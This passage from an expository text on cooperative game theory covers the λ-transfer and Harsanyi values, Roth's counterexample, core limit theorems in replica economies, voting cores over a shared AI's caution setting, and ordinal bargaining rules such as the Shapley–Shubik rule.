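With two people, the λ-transfer value is the same as the Nash bargaining solution. The product *x*√*y* is also largest at 66.7 and 33.3. The two methods also agree on the choice between policies P and Q if Dana and Eli may use lotteries. Nash bargaining gives Q, where the product of their utilities is 20, compared with 12 under P. With weights of 5 for Dana and 4 for Eli, each has a weighted utility of 20 under Q, and the total is 40, compared with 38 under P. If we triple Dana's numbers, her weight falls to 5/3 and the λ-transfer method still gives Q.

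### Changes of unit and curved relabellings

Although the λ-transfer value adds weighted utilities, rescaling one person's utility doesn't change the outcome it selects, as the example with tripled numbers showed. If we multiply Eli's utility for computing time by 10, his weight falls from about 11.5 to about 1.15, and he still gets 33.3 hours. When we multiply one person's utility by a number and divide that person's weight by the same number, every coalition's weighted total stays the same. We can also choose each person's zero separately, as long as we shift the utility they can get alone by the same amount as the rest of their utilities.

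The method fails only when the relabelling is curved, meaning that it changes the relative sizes of one person's own utility differences. For example, the curved relabelling from √*y* to *y* moves the outcome from 66.7 and 33.3 to 50 and 50. No choice of weights can undo this change, because a weight multiplies all of a person's utility differences by the same number.

Whether this matters depends on where Eli's numbers came from. If we know only that he prefers more hours to fewer, then √*y* and *y* represent the same ranking, and the difference between 33.3 and 50 hours comes only from an arbitrary choice between them.

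Suppose instead that Eli says he is indifferent between 25 hours for certain and a coin toss between 0 and 100 hours. This fits √*y*, because √25 is 5, halfway between 0 and √100. Under *y*, he would be indifferent between the toss and 50 hours for certain. The square root now represents his aversion to risk, so replacing it with *y* would misrepresent his preferences.

Even then, someone could object that Eli gets 16.7 fewer hours because of his attitude to gambles, although dividing the computing time involves no gamble. The core contains both divisions, along with every other division that uses all 100 hours, and gives no reason to prefer either. Shapley thought that some measure of the intensity of preferences was unavoidable in bargaining, since people must decide how badly they want things as well as what they want. He also argued that rankings alone could not support a satisfactory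 theory of bargaining.

### What the weights compare

In *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (reprinted 1988), Shapley accepts that comparisons of utility are an unsound foundation for a theory, but argues that they can properly enter as a "nonbasic, derivative concept". In *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games* (2015), Kohlberg and Neyman liken the weights to market prices. The data of a game determine weights at which no transfer is necessary, just as the supplies and preferences in an economy determine prices at which every trade can go through.

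In the computing example, a weight of 11.5 means that, at the chosen division, raising Eli's utility slightly lowers Dana's by 11.5 times as many units. It does not mean that Eli's satisfaction matters 11.5 times as much. If Dana and Eli had 400 hours to divide instead of 100, Eli's weight would double to about 23, even though neither person had changed. The weights therefore do not resolve Robbins's doubt about comparing utility between people.

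The method does make a judgement about how to share, since it gives Dana and Eli equal gains after weighting. Aumann's axioms help to show where that judgement comes from. The main ones are these:

- **Efficiency:** every value is Pareto optimal.
- **Scale covariance:** a change in one person's unit changes that person's payoff to match and has no effect on the real outcome.
- **Unanimity:** if people gain a fixed amount of transferable utility only when a certain coalition cooperates, the members of that coalition share it equally.
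- **Conditional additivity:** if we add a value of one game to a value of another and the result is Pareto optimal in the combined game, it is a value of the combined game.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** a value remains a value if other options open to the whole group disappear.

Only the λ-transfer value satisfies these axioms and two technical conditions. The proof applies to games that have at least one such value and a smooth boundary to what everyone can achieve together. Equal sharing comes from the unanimity axiom, which applies when people can exchange utility one for one. The other axioms extend it to games in which they cannot.

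The weights do not appear in the axioms. Aumann regards this as important, because critics had often questioned what the weights mean. The weights come from the efficiency requirement. Each point on a smooth boundary maximizes the weighted sum for only one set of weights, up to a common multiple. If the sum of two efficient outcomes is efficient in the combined game, the two outcomes must therefore share the same weights. We can then add their TU games, and the additivity of the Shapley value gives the result.

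Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of the axioms. Aumann defends it with a story about a committee that chose a speaker from three candidates after a long discussion. He then remembered that one of the rejected candidates would be travelling and suggested reopening the question. The others, including a recent critic of the axiom, thought he was joking. Aumann admits that the axiom is less convincing if a value is meant to be an average of possible outcomes, since removing some of them can change the average. Without this axiom, other solutions satisfy the remaining conditions, but they can select only from the λ-transfer values.

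Some games have several λ-transfer values, each with its own weights. Aumann sees no problem in this and compares it to law, where more than one rule may apply to a case and a judge must choose. Other games have no λ-transfer value. Aumann gives an odd example in which two people each have 0 alone but can never both get back to 0 once they act together. Kohlberg and Neyman prove that every finite game described by its players' strategies has a solution of this kind, but they allow some weights to be zero. If a person's weight is zero, that person's utility does not affect the weighted total. Aumann excludes zero weights, partly because he finds their meaning "murky".

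### Harsanyi's value

In 1963, six years before Shapley's paper appeared in print, John Harsanyi published another extension of the Shapley value to NTU games. Myerson, in *Fictitious-Transfer Solutions in Cooperative Game Theory* (1992), treats Harsanyi's paper as the breakthrough that led to the general method of imaginary transfers.

Harsanyi's value also uses comparison weights, but it requires smaller coalitions to share in ways they could carry out. We start with each person alone and move up through larger coalitions. Each coalition gives its members equal dividends, measured in weighted utility. Members add these to what they have already received from smaller coalitions inside it, and the resulting payoffs must lie on the boundary of what the coalition can achieve. For the coalition of everyone, the payoffs must also maximize the weighted sum of utilities. The λ-transfer value requires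 feasibility only for the coalition of everyone and credits smaller coalitions with totals they may be unable to divide.

Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, points out that the Shapley NTU value and the Harsanyi value both reduce to the Shapley value in TU games and to the Nash bargaining solution with two people, and that neither depends on the units chosen for each person's utility. Hart had also found axioms for the Harsanyi value that look identical to Aumann's for the Shapley NTU value. But Aumann's axioms apply to a single list of everyone's payoffs, whereas Hart's apply to a collection of lists, one for each coalition.

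Hart contrasts both values with the egalitarian solutions studied by Kalai and Samet, which take the rate of exchange between people as given. A lottery between P and Q gives Dana and Eli equal gains only if Q has a probability of 80 per cent, and each then gains 4.4. If we triple Dana's numbers, no such lottery gives them equal gains. A change of unit therefore leaves these solutions unaffected only if the change is the same for everyone.

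### The dispute over Roth's example

The λ-transfer value can select an outcome that two people would both want to leave. Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, argued that both Shapley's and Harsanyi's solutions give "highly counter-intuitive" results in some games. His best-known example has three people, here called Dana, Eli and Fay.

Dana and Eli can make a deal that gives each of them 1/2. Either of them can instead make a deal with Fay that gives Fay the larger share, say 3/4, and her partner 1/4. A person without a deal gets 0. All three together can choose any of the three deals or a lottery over those deals.

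Dana and Eli both do best by dealing with each other, and they do not need Fay's consent. Any lottery with some chance of another deal leaves both of them with less than 1/2, so they block it. The core therefore contains only (1/2, 1/2, 0).

The λ-transfer value gives everyone 1/3. With weights of 1, every pair has a total of 1, and so do all three people together. The three people are symmetric in the resulting TU game, so its Shapley value is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A lottery that chooses Dana and Eli's deal with probability 5/9 and each of Fay's deals with probability 2/9 achieves this outcome without transfers.

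The trouble comes from step 2 of the method, which assigns Dana and Fay a total of 1, the same as Dana and Eli, even though Dana can never get more than 1/4 of the total with Fay. If Dana and Fay could divide their total freely, Fay would have a real chance of winning Dana over, but without transfers she can offer Dana only half as much as Eli can.

Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, calculated Harsanyi's value for Roth's game and for a related example by Wayne Shafer, and reported that the difficulties "disappear". We can follow the calculation in our version with weights of 1. Dana and Eli's coalition gives each of them a dividend of 1/2. Dana's coalition with Fay can give equal dividends of only 1/4, because Dana can get no more than that from it, and the same is true of Eli's coalition with Fay. Dana and Eli now have 3/4 each and Fay has 1/2, a total of 2. Only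 1 is available, so the coalition of all three takes back 1/3 from each person, which leaves Dana and Eli with 5/12 each and Fay with 1/6.

Harsanyi's value is much closer to the core, and it gets closer as the share that Fay leaves to a partner shrinks. But Dana and Eli can get 1/2 each by themselves, so they would still block it.

Aumann (1985) replied in defence of the λ-transfer value in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*. Equal thirds is easier to defend if Dana and Eli cannot be sure of reaching each other first. Suppose Fay offers Dana 1/4. If Dana refuses, Fay may go to Eli, and if Eli accepts, Dana gets nothing. Eli has the same worry, so either of them could deal with Fay for fear of being left out. The λ-transfer value would then reflect the prospects of all three before anyone knows which deal will happen.

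This defence is weaker when Dana and Eli can talk before they answer Fay. Each knows the other has no better option, so neither has a good reason to accept 1/4. The defence also weakens as Fay's offer shrinks, although the λ-transfer value remains at equal thirds.

Part of the disagreement is about what a value is for. In his 1983 paper, Aumann describes a value as a reasonable compromise or an arbitrator's decision that takes account of everyone's alternatives. He contrasts it with outcomes that are stable in themselves, such as those in the core. By that standard, a value need not be immune to blocking. But an arbitrator who proposed equal thirds would still have to explain to Dana and Eli why they should give up a deal that is better for both of them and that Fay cannot prevent.

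Harsanyi (1980), in *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"*, responded that cooperative solutions in general often lead to such difficulties. He recommended modelling the bargaining itself, with explicit offers and replies. Roth (1986) answered Aumann, and Aumann (1986) replied, both also under the title *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*. In his survey, Hart declined to take sides and suggested that the truth lay "somewhere in between".

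The conflict in the λ-transfer value comes from combining imaginary transfers with the Shapley value's rule for sharing, not from the transfers alone. Myerson notes that the transfers can extend any TU solution to NTU games. Extending the core this way gives the inner core. An outcome belongs to the inner core if, for some weights, its weighted payoffs lie in the core of the weighted TU game. Every such outcome is also in the ordinary core, because any coalition that could make all its members better off could also raise its weighted total. In Roth's example, weights of 1 for Dana and Eli and 1/4 for Fay put (1/2, 1/2, 0) in the inner core. On their own, Dana and Fay would then have a weighted total of about 0.44, less than the 0.5 they already have.

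However, the inner core is not ordinally invariant. When Ana and Ben divided ten hours and we squared their utilities, the five-hour split no longer maximised any weighted sum of those utilities. So if they cannot use lotteries, squaring removes that split from the inner core but leaves it in the ordinary core.

The values also conflict less with the core in large markets. Hart reports that when many people compete and each is insignificant, outcomes selected by the values lie approximately in the core. He conjectures that Shapley's version is better suited to such games than Harsanyi's, because it depends less on coalitions of intermediate size.

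### Which relabellings each solution survives

The table assumes that we relabel both the outcomes and what every coalition can achieve. For solutions that add up utilities, it also assumes that we recalculate the totals from the new numbers. The last column allows each person's scale to be curved in its own way.

| Solution | Same change of unit for everyone | Own zero for each person | Own unit for each person | Own increasing function for each person |
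|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU core | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inner core | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash bargaining | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| λ-transfer value | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harsanyi's value | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal gains over no agreement | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Largest sum of utilities | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| TU core, nucleolus and Shapley value | Yes | Yes | No | No |

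## How much the core leaves undecided

The core cuts Ana, Ben and Chloe's choice from four plans to two. In other games it leaves one outcome, a wide range of outcomes or none, depending on what smaller groups can achieve on their own.

We have to measure a core's width in something other than utility, because relabelling utilities can stretch or shrink any length measured in them. When Dana and Eli divide 100 hours of computing time, for example, the core is 100 hours wide whatever utility scales we use.

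### Pure bargaining

In pure bargaining, only the whole group can achieve anything better than the disagreement point. One person can block an outcome that is worse for them than no agreement, and the whole group can block an outcome if another is better for everyone. Any other coalition can block only what its members could already block alone. The core therefore contains every Pareto optimal outcome that leaves nobody worse off than at the disagreement point.

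Ties can add other outcomes to the core, as in Bhattacharya's two-person example, where one person could have gained without making the other worse off. Border (2006), in *Core of a replica economy*, notes that this cannot happen when people trade goods, always want more of every good and have preferences without sudden jumps. Whoever gains could then give the other a small part of the gain, and both would be better off.

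In pure bargaining, the more people gain by cooperating, the wider the core is. Suppose Dana could get 30 hours elsewhere and Eli could get 20. Dana's share in the core can then be anything from 30 to 80 of the 100 hours. That range of 50 hours is exactly what their agreement adds. If each could get 49 hours elsewhere, the range would be only 2 hours.

Adding people leaves more undecided if smaller groups remain powerless. Dividing 100 hours between two people leaves one number open, and dividing them among three leaves two. Edgeworth (1881) found in *Mathematical Psychics* that if *m* people negotiate a contract with at least *m* adjustable terms, the possible agreements usually form a set of *m* − 1 dimensions, so ten people leave nine numbers open.

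Edgeworth called a contract a settlement if no change to it would have the consent of all its parties. He called it a final settlement if, in addition, nobody could upset it by making new contracts with other people in the market. We now call the set of final settlements the core. Edgeworth described contract as indeterminate when there was an indefinite number of final settlements.

Edgeworth's example was Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday. The two have to agree on a wage and an amount of work, and most combinations could be changed in a way that benefits both. The rest form a curve. At one end Friday does no better than he would working for himself, and at the other Crusoe gains nothing from hiring him. Every move along the curve helps one and hurts the other, which Edgeworth described as "deadlock, undecidable opposition of interests". He also complained that this indeterminacy encourages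 haggling and concealment, since each side benefits from hiding how little it would accept.

According to HET Website's *Determinacy Restored*, Edgeworth wanted an arbitrator to end the deadlock by choosing the core outcome with the largest sum of utilities. Summing utilities requires the comparison between people that the core avoids, and the chosen outcome can give one side the whole gain from trade. Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, works through a trade between two people who each start with a utility of 0. The largest total in the core is about 24.5, reached when the first trader takes the whole gain.

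### Adding competitors

Competition can narrow the range without an arbitrator. Suppose *r* people each own one unit of good A, and another *r* people each own one unit of good B. Everyone ranks bundles by the product of the two amounts, so they prefer half a unit of each good (a product of 0.25) to a whole unit of one good and none of the other (a product of 0).

We start with one owner of each good. In any Pareto optimal division, each person holds equal amounts of A and B, because otherwise one would have too much A relative to B, the other too much B relative to A, and both would gain from a swap. These divisions form a straight line, and Shubik shows that the same is true for a wider family of shared tastes. Let *t* be the share of each good that the A-owner ends with, so the B-owner ends with 1 − *t* of each. Since neither person can get a product above 0 alone, the core contains every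 *t* from 0 to 1, including the two extremes in which one person gets everything.

If there is a second owner of each good and *t* is 0.4, each A-owner has 0.4 of both goods, with a product of 0.16, and each B-owner has 0.6 of both, with a product of 0.36. Both A-owners can do better by leaving with only one B-owner. Those three own two units of A and one unit of B, which they can divide as follows.

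| Person | Good A | Good B | Product after leaving | Product before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each A-owner | 0.57 | 0.285 | 0.162 | 0.160 |
| The B-owner who joins them | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.370 | 0.360 |

All three gain, so they block the division. The other B-owner now has nobody to trade with and would accept worse terms in order to trade. Edgeworth used the same argument in 1881. Near either end of the curve, where the terms favour one side, a trader on that side can join both traders on the other side and leave a rival "out in the cold".

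We can find the whole core for any *r*. In the core, all A-owners are equally well off, and so are all B-owners. Otherwise, the worst-off A-owner and the worst-off B-owner could leave together and both do better. We then only need to determine *t*.

1. Relabel everyone's utility as the square root of the product, which the theorem on relabelling allows. A person with *t* of each good then has a utility of *t*.
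2. A coalition of *m* A-owners and *n* B-owners has *m* units of A and *n* units of B. One person who held all of it would have a utility of √(*mn*). If the members each take the same fraction of both goods, they divide √(*mn*) in those fractions, and no other division gives a larger total. The coalition can therefore share out √(*mn*) in any way.
3. Under the original division, its members have a total of *mt* + *n*(1 − *t*). They can all gain by leaving exactly when this is less than √(*mn*).
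4. Write *k* for √(*m*/*n*). Dividing the condition by *n* and rearranging gives *t*(*k*² − 1) < *k* − 1. If the coalition has more A-owners than B-owners, *k* is above 1, and it blocks when *t* < 1/(1 + *k*). With equal numbers it never blocks.
5. The coalition that rules out the most low values of *t* has *k* as close to 1 as possible, but still above it. With *r* people on each side, that means *r* A-owners and *r* − 1 B-owners. The lower limit of the core is therefore 1/(1 + √(*r*/(*r* − 1))), and by symmetry the upper limit is one minus that number.

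The sums in steps 2 and 3 only describe what each coalition can achieve, as *v*(*S*) does in a TU game, so they involve no comparison of utility between people.

| Owners of each good | Core values of *t* | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.414 to 0.586 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.449 to 0.551 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.487 to 0.513 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.4987 to 0.5013 | 0.003 |

Adding a second pair of traders removes about 83 per cent of the original range. After that, the width of the range is roughly 1/(4*r*), so doubling the number of traders halves it.

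### The limit theorem

In this economy the core shrinks toward *t* = 1/2, which is also what an ordinary market would produce. If one unit of A trades for one unit of B, each person sells half of what they own and buys half a unit of the other good. This is a competitive equilibrium, an outcome in which everyone buys the best bundle they can afford at the going prices and supply equals demand.

Edgeworth proved that, with two goods and two types of people, the core shrinks to the competitive equilibria. Lopes and Turchick recount that Herbert Scarf and Gerard Debreu extended the result to any finite number of goods and people eighty years later. Weller's *Limit Theorems on the Core of a Many Good Economy* (1979) describes the setting of their 1963 theorem, in which people of the same type own the same goods and have the same preferences. The number of types is fixed, and the economy grows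 by adding equal numbers of each type.

Border's version of the theorem makes three assumptions about preferences:

- They are continuous, so a tiny change in a bundle cannot cause a jump in how much someone likes it.
- Everybody prefers more of any good.
- A mixture of two different bundles that someone likes equally is better for that person than either bundle.

**Theorem.** If an allocation stays in the core no matter how many copies of each person we add, then there are prices at which every person's bundle costs the same as the goods they started with, and no bundle they prefer costs less.

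This is almost a competitive equilibrium, but a preferred bundle might cost the same as the one a person receives, so Border calls the result a quasi-equilibrium. The product ranking violates the second and third assumptions when a person has none of one good, but the direct calculation above does not rely on those assumptions.

The proof uses the same idea as step 5. For each type of person, take all the trades that would make them better off than the proposed allocation does. Suppose a mixture of these trades, weighted 3/5 on one type and 2/5 on another, balances, so that what some people give up is what others receive. Once there are three copies of everyone, three people of the first type and two of the second can carry out the trades and block the allocation. A larger population makes finer mixtures possible, such as 10 to 9 or 100 to 99. So if an allocation can't be blocked however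 large the population gets, no mixture of improving trades balances. A standard result in geometry then implies that there are prices at which, in every improving trade, what a person receives is worth at least as much as what they give up.

However much the core shrinks, it still contains every competitive equilibrium. If a coalition could make all its members better off than at an equilibrium, each member's new bundle would have to cost more at equilibrium prices than that person could afford. But the coalition can only share out the goods it already owns, so its bundles cannot cost more in total than those goods are worth.

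Even in the limit, more than one outcome may remain. Debreu (1975) explains in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium* that requiring a single equilibrium turned out to be too strong. Well-behaved economies have a finite number of equilibria, but Shubik warns that income can be distributed very differently from one to another. Choosing between them would again help some people at the expense of others.

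### Groups that bargain as one

The range of outcomes in the core depends more on how many groups can act separately than on how many people there are. Edgeworth concluded that when traders on both sides form equal combinations, such as trade unions and employers' associations, the contract is as indeterminate as if each combination were one trader. In the worked economy, ten owners of each good acting separately leave a range of 0.487 to 0.513. If they form blocs of five that never split, there are two blocs on each side and the range widens to between 0.414 and 0.586. If all ten on each side unite, the core again includes every value from 0 to 1.

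Limits on who can deal with whom have a similar effect. Edgeworth imagined equal numbers of masters and servants, where each servant works for at most one master and each master employs at most one servant. The equivalent rule in our economy allows only coalitions of one A-owner and one B-owner. Because these coalitions have equal numbers on each side, they cannot upset any common value of *t*. The range is therefore the same for a million pairs as for a single pair.

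In his most striking case, he supposed that 1,000 people belong to cooperatives of 100, whose members must all agree on how to reward labour and capital. The outcome is no more determinate than with ten individuals.

### One policy for everybody

Edgeworth expected the same indeterminacy in politics, within and between nations, because politics generally has nothing like perfect competition. He also described the simplest case of indeterminacy, in which two people must agree on a single quantity. Every value between their two favourites is stable because any change would take one of them further from their favourite.

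Suppose five people share an AI and must choose one setting for how cautious it should be, from 0 to 1. Their favourite settings are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Each likes a setting less the further it moves from their favourite in either direction. We don't need to know how anyone compares a setting that is too high with one that is too low.

If a change needs everyone's consent, the core runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Any increase from a setting in this range is worse for the person who wants 0.1, and any decrease is worse for the person who wants 0.9. Below 0.1, all five would agree to an increase.

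If a change needs four of the five votes, the core runs from 0.3 to 0.6. At 0.2, for example, the four people with favourites of 0.3 or more would vote to move up to 0.3. At 0.3, only three people want a higher setting, which is one too few. The same reasoning about moves down gives the upper limit of 0.6.

| People needed for a change | Core | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
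| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Empty | None |

Depending on the decision rule, the core for the same five people with the same preferences can cover most of the scale or a single point. People's utilities don't help us choose between the rules, so a group that wants a narrow core has to justify its threshold on other grounds.

Copying the population has no effect on the core here, although it quickly narrowed the core in the exchange economy. With a thousand copies of each person, a change that needs unanimity must still satisfy somebody who wants 0.1 and somebody who wants 0.9, so the core is still 0.1 to 0.9. Under a four-fifths rule, it is still 0.3 to 0.6.

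Adding people can widen the unanimity core but never narrow it. If people's favourites are spread uniformly at random between 0 and 1, its average width is about 0.67 with five people and 0.98 with a hundred. Under a four-fifths rule, the core for a large population would run from about 0.2 to 0.8, and adding more people would hardly change it.

The difference comes from what a coalition can take with it when it leaves. Two A-owners and a B-owner can take their own goods and trade among themselves without the consent of the person they leave behind, but nobody can take away part of a shared setting. If people could run separate copies of the AI at no cost, each would choose their own favourite setting and they would have nothing to negotiate.

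### When the core is empty

Making change easier removes outcomes from the core, sometimes all of them. If any two of the five people can change the setting, the two who want 0.6 and 0.9 will raise any setting below 0.6, and the two who want 0.1 and 0.3 will lower any setting above 0.3. Every setting is below 0.6, above 0.3, or both, so the core is empty.

This rule is odd because two separate pairs can overrule each other indefinitely. But ordinary majority rule can also produce an empty core. In an example from Kaneko and Wooders, three people decide by majority how to divide one dollar. Whatever the division, somebody has a positive share, and the other two can take it and split it between them. The core is therefore empty, whereas under unanimity it would contain every division of the dollar.

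A second policy dimension can have the same effect. Suppose three people must choose both how cautious their AI is and how long its answers are, and each prefers whichever combination is closer to their own favourite. We can draw the three favourites as the corners of a triangle. If change needs unanimity, the core is every combination on or inside the triangle. Edgeworth described the same region, with curved sides to allow for more general preferences.

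If any two of the three people can make a change, the core is empty. A point in the core would have to lie on the line segment between each pair of favourites, because otherwise that pair could move to the nearest point on their segment and both be closer to what they want. The three favourites form a triangle, and no point lies on all three of its sides.

Economies with private goods have some protection against this. *The Epsilon Core of a Large Replica Game* cites Scarf's 1967 proof that exchange economies satisfying a convexity condition have non-empty cores, but notes that the proof depends on people exchanging private goods. For shared policies, only the pattern of preferences or the threshold can guarantee a non-empty core. On the caution scale, a majority of three was enough because all five people had preferences that fell away on either side of a favourite. Without that pattern,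 the counting test for voting games shows that a majority of three out of five guarantees a non-empty core for at most two policies. A threshold of four guarantees it for at most four policies, and only unanimity guarantees it for any finite number.

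## Whether rankings alone can single out one outcome

In pure bargaining, where only the whole group can improve on the disagreement point, the core leaves a wide range of outcomes open. Either people's rankings contain too little information to pick one outcome, or the core does not use all the information they contain. Which of these is true depends on the number of people.

A bargaining problem consists of the payoff lists the whole group can achieve and the disagreement point. A bargaining rule picks one achievable payoff list from each problem. We want the rule to be ordinal, efficient and symmetric. An ordinal rule picks the same outcome however people's utilities are relabelled. An efficient rule always picks a Pareto optimal outcome. A symmetric rule gives people equal payoffs whenever the problem looks the same from each person's position.

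A rule can easily meet any two of these conditions. A rule under which people never agree is ordinal and symmetric but inefficient. A rule that gives Dana everything is ordinal and efficient but favours Dana. A rule that gives everyone equal gains in utility can be efficient and symmetric, but it isn't ordinal, because relabelling one person's utility changes which gains count as equal.

### Two people

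Shapley showed in 1969 that no rule for two people has all three properties. Suppose Dana and Eli divide some computing time, and each person's utility equals their share. If *x* is Dana's utility and *y* is Eli's, efficient divisions satisfy *x* + *y* = 1. Without an agreement, both get 0. We relabel Dana's utility as *x*² and Eli's as 2*y* − *y*². Both functions increase strictly from 0 to 1.

1. On the frontier, *y* = 1 − *x*, so Eli's new number is 2(1 − *x*) − (1 − *x*)², which equals 1 − *x*². The new numbers again add up to 1.
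2. The relabelled problem therefore has the same frontier and the same disagreement point as the original. A rule that sees only payoffs cannot tell the two problems apart, so it must pick the same payoff list in both.
3. An ordinal rule must also pick, in the relabelled problem, the relabelled version of its original choice. Its choice must therefore be a list that the relabelling leaves in place.
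4. Dana's number stays in place only if *x*² = *x*, which means that *x* is 0 or 1. The equal split (1/2, 1/2), for example, moves to (1/4, 3/4).

An ordinal and efficient rule must therefore give everything to Dana or everything to Eli. Any other two-person problem whose frontier is an unbroken, falling curve can be relabelled into this one, so the rule must favour the same person every time. If we drop efficiency, Safra and Samet (2004) list only two more possibilities in *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players*: the disagreement point, and the infeasible outcome in which each person gets everything.

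We can extend the argument to solutions that, like the core, may keep several outcomes. Replacing *x*² with *xᵏ* and 2*y* − *y*² with 1 − (1 − *y*)ᵏ also maps the problem onto itself for any positive *k*. By choosing *k*, we can move any compromise to any other. An ordinal solution that keeps one compromise between Dana and Eli must therefore keep them all. With two people, the core's indeterminacy follows from using only ordinal utilities.

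This conclusion applies to rules that use only utilities. "Give each person half the hours" is efficient, treats Dana and Eli alike and gives the same result when we relabel their utilities, but applying it requires knowing the hours. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that critics have objected to welfarism, the assumption that only payoffs matter. Dropping this assumption helps most when the outcomes have a natural unit such as hours, which a choice between policies may lack.

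Another option is to allow only relabellings that treat both people's scales alike. In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, Myerson (1977) proved that four conditions, including one about sequences of bargaining problems, force a two-person rule to equalise gains on some pair of utility scales. But someone must then say which of Dana's gains on those scales matches which of Eli's.

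Information about timing can also help single out an outcome. *Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) assumes that the set of possible agreements grows gradually and that people settle each stage before moving to the next. It derives an ordinal solution for any number of people, including two. At each moment, the solution divides the new gains according to the rate at which people can exchange utility along the current frontier.

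In the earlier example, Dana's utility for *x* hours was *x*, Eli's for *y* hours was √*y*, and Nash bargaining gave Dana 66.7 of 100 hours. If the hours instead arrive in tiny batches and they use Nash bargaining on each batch, they end up with 50 hours each. Over a tiny batch, Eli's square root is almost a straight line, so its curvature no longer affects the division. O'Neill and colleagues show that many other bargaining rules lead to the same limit. However, two agendas, or sequences in which options become available, can produce different agreements even if they end with the same options.

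### A third person

With three people, an ordinal, efficient and symmetric rule exists, called the Shapley–Shubik rule. Shubik published it in 1982 without saying where it came from, and later authors credit either Shapley alone or Shapley and Shubik together.

1. Start from the disagreement point (*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃).
2. Find numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ such that (*a*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃), (*x*₁, *a*₂, *x*₃) and (*x*₁, *x*₂, *a*₃) all lie on the frontier. Any two people could then have their new numbers if the third stayed at the old one.
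3. Use (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) as the new starting point and repeat step 2. This point may be infeasible, but it is only a stage in the calculation.
4. The rule picks the point that the sequence approaches.

Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay divide one unit of computing time and get nothing without an agreement. The frontier is *x* + *y* + *z* = 1, and all three have the same number at every stage.

| Old number | Condition | New number | Distance from 1/3 |
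|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 2*x* = 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 too high |
| 1/2 | 1/2 + 2*x* = 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 too low |
| 1/4 | 1/4 + 2*x* = 1 | 3/8 | 1/24 too high |
| 3/8 | 3/8 + 2*x* = 1 | 5/16 | 1/48 too low |

The sequence tends to 1/3, so each person gets a third of the time. Every step depends only on whether certain payoff lists lie on the frontier. Relabelling utilities doesn't change whether they do, so the rule is ordinal.

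The method requires step 2 to have exactly one solution. Safra and Samet prove that it does by keeping Fay at her old number and sliding along the frontier from outcomes that favour Eli to outcomes that favour Dana. At each point, we work out what Fay could get if Dana kept her payoff and Eli fell back to his old number. This amount shrinks as we slide, because Dana keeps more. We also work out what Fay could get if Eli kept his payoff and Dana fell back to her old number, which grows because Eli keeps less. The two amounts are equal at exactly one point, which is the solution.

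With two people, the same procedure never converges. From (0, 0), step 2 requires (0, *x*₂) and (*x*₁, 0) to be on the frontier, which gives (1, 1). From (1, 1), it leads back to (0, 0), so the sequence alternates between these two points. When *n* people divide one unit, each step moves to the other side of an equal share and multiplies the distance from it by 1/(*n* − 1), so the distance halves with three people but stays the same with two.

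Shapley's impossibility argument also fails with three people, because the only relabelling that maps the problem onto itself is the one that changes nothing. If Eli gives Dana a small amount of time while Fay's share stays fixed, the relabelled utilities must still add up to 1, so Dana's gain on her new scale equals Eli's loss on his.

Suppose Eli makes the same transfer from the same starting share, but Dana starts with a different amount and Fay makes up the difference. Eli's loss is the same as before, so Dana's gain must be too. Equal transfers thus add equal amounts to Dana's number wherever she starts. Her relabelling must then be a straight line, and since it keeps 0 and 1 in place, it leaves all her numbers unchanged. Without Fay, Eli's share would determine Dana's, so we could not vary Dana's starting share while holding Eli's fixed.

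When three people divide a single good that everyone wants more of, we can use the amount each person receives as their utility. If nobody gets anything without an agreement, every ordinal, efficient and symmetric rule must then divide the good equally. Kıbrıs (2004) suggested in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments* that this may be why equal division is so common in bargaining experiments, but knew of no such experiment with three people.

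If people would get different amounts of the good without an agreement, the rule gives each of them the same gain over that amount. For example, if the three have 120 hours to divide, and without an agreement Dana could get 30 hours and the others none, she gets 60 and the others get 30 each.

Negotiation can also lead to the Shapley–Shubik rule. *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) describes a game in which one person makes an offer to another. If they agree, the third person can make a counter-offer to either of them. Anyone left out of an agreement can usually demand another round. If Dana makes the first offer to Eli, the shares depend on the maximum number of rounds.

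| Maximum rounds | Dana | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 3/8 | 5/16 |

As the maximum number of rounds increases, all three shares approach 1/3. The prediction is unique only if people prefer to finish early and break certain other ties in a specified way.

An agreement under the rule may no longer hold after someone leaves. If Fay leaves with her 40 of the 120 hours, Dana and Eli have 80 to divide, and by Shapley's result no ordinal, efficient rule can select 40 each. The core avoids this problem because it keeps every efficient division of the 80 hours.

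### Which of Nash's axioms has to give way

Nash characterised his bargaining solution with four axioms: efficiency, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and invariance to the choice of zero and unit for each person's utility. If we strengthen the last to ordinal invariance, no rule satisfies all four, even with three people.

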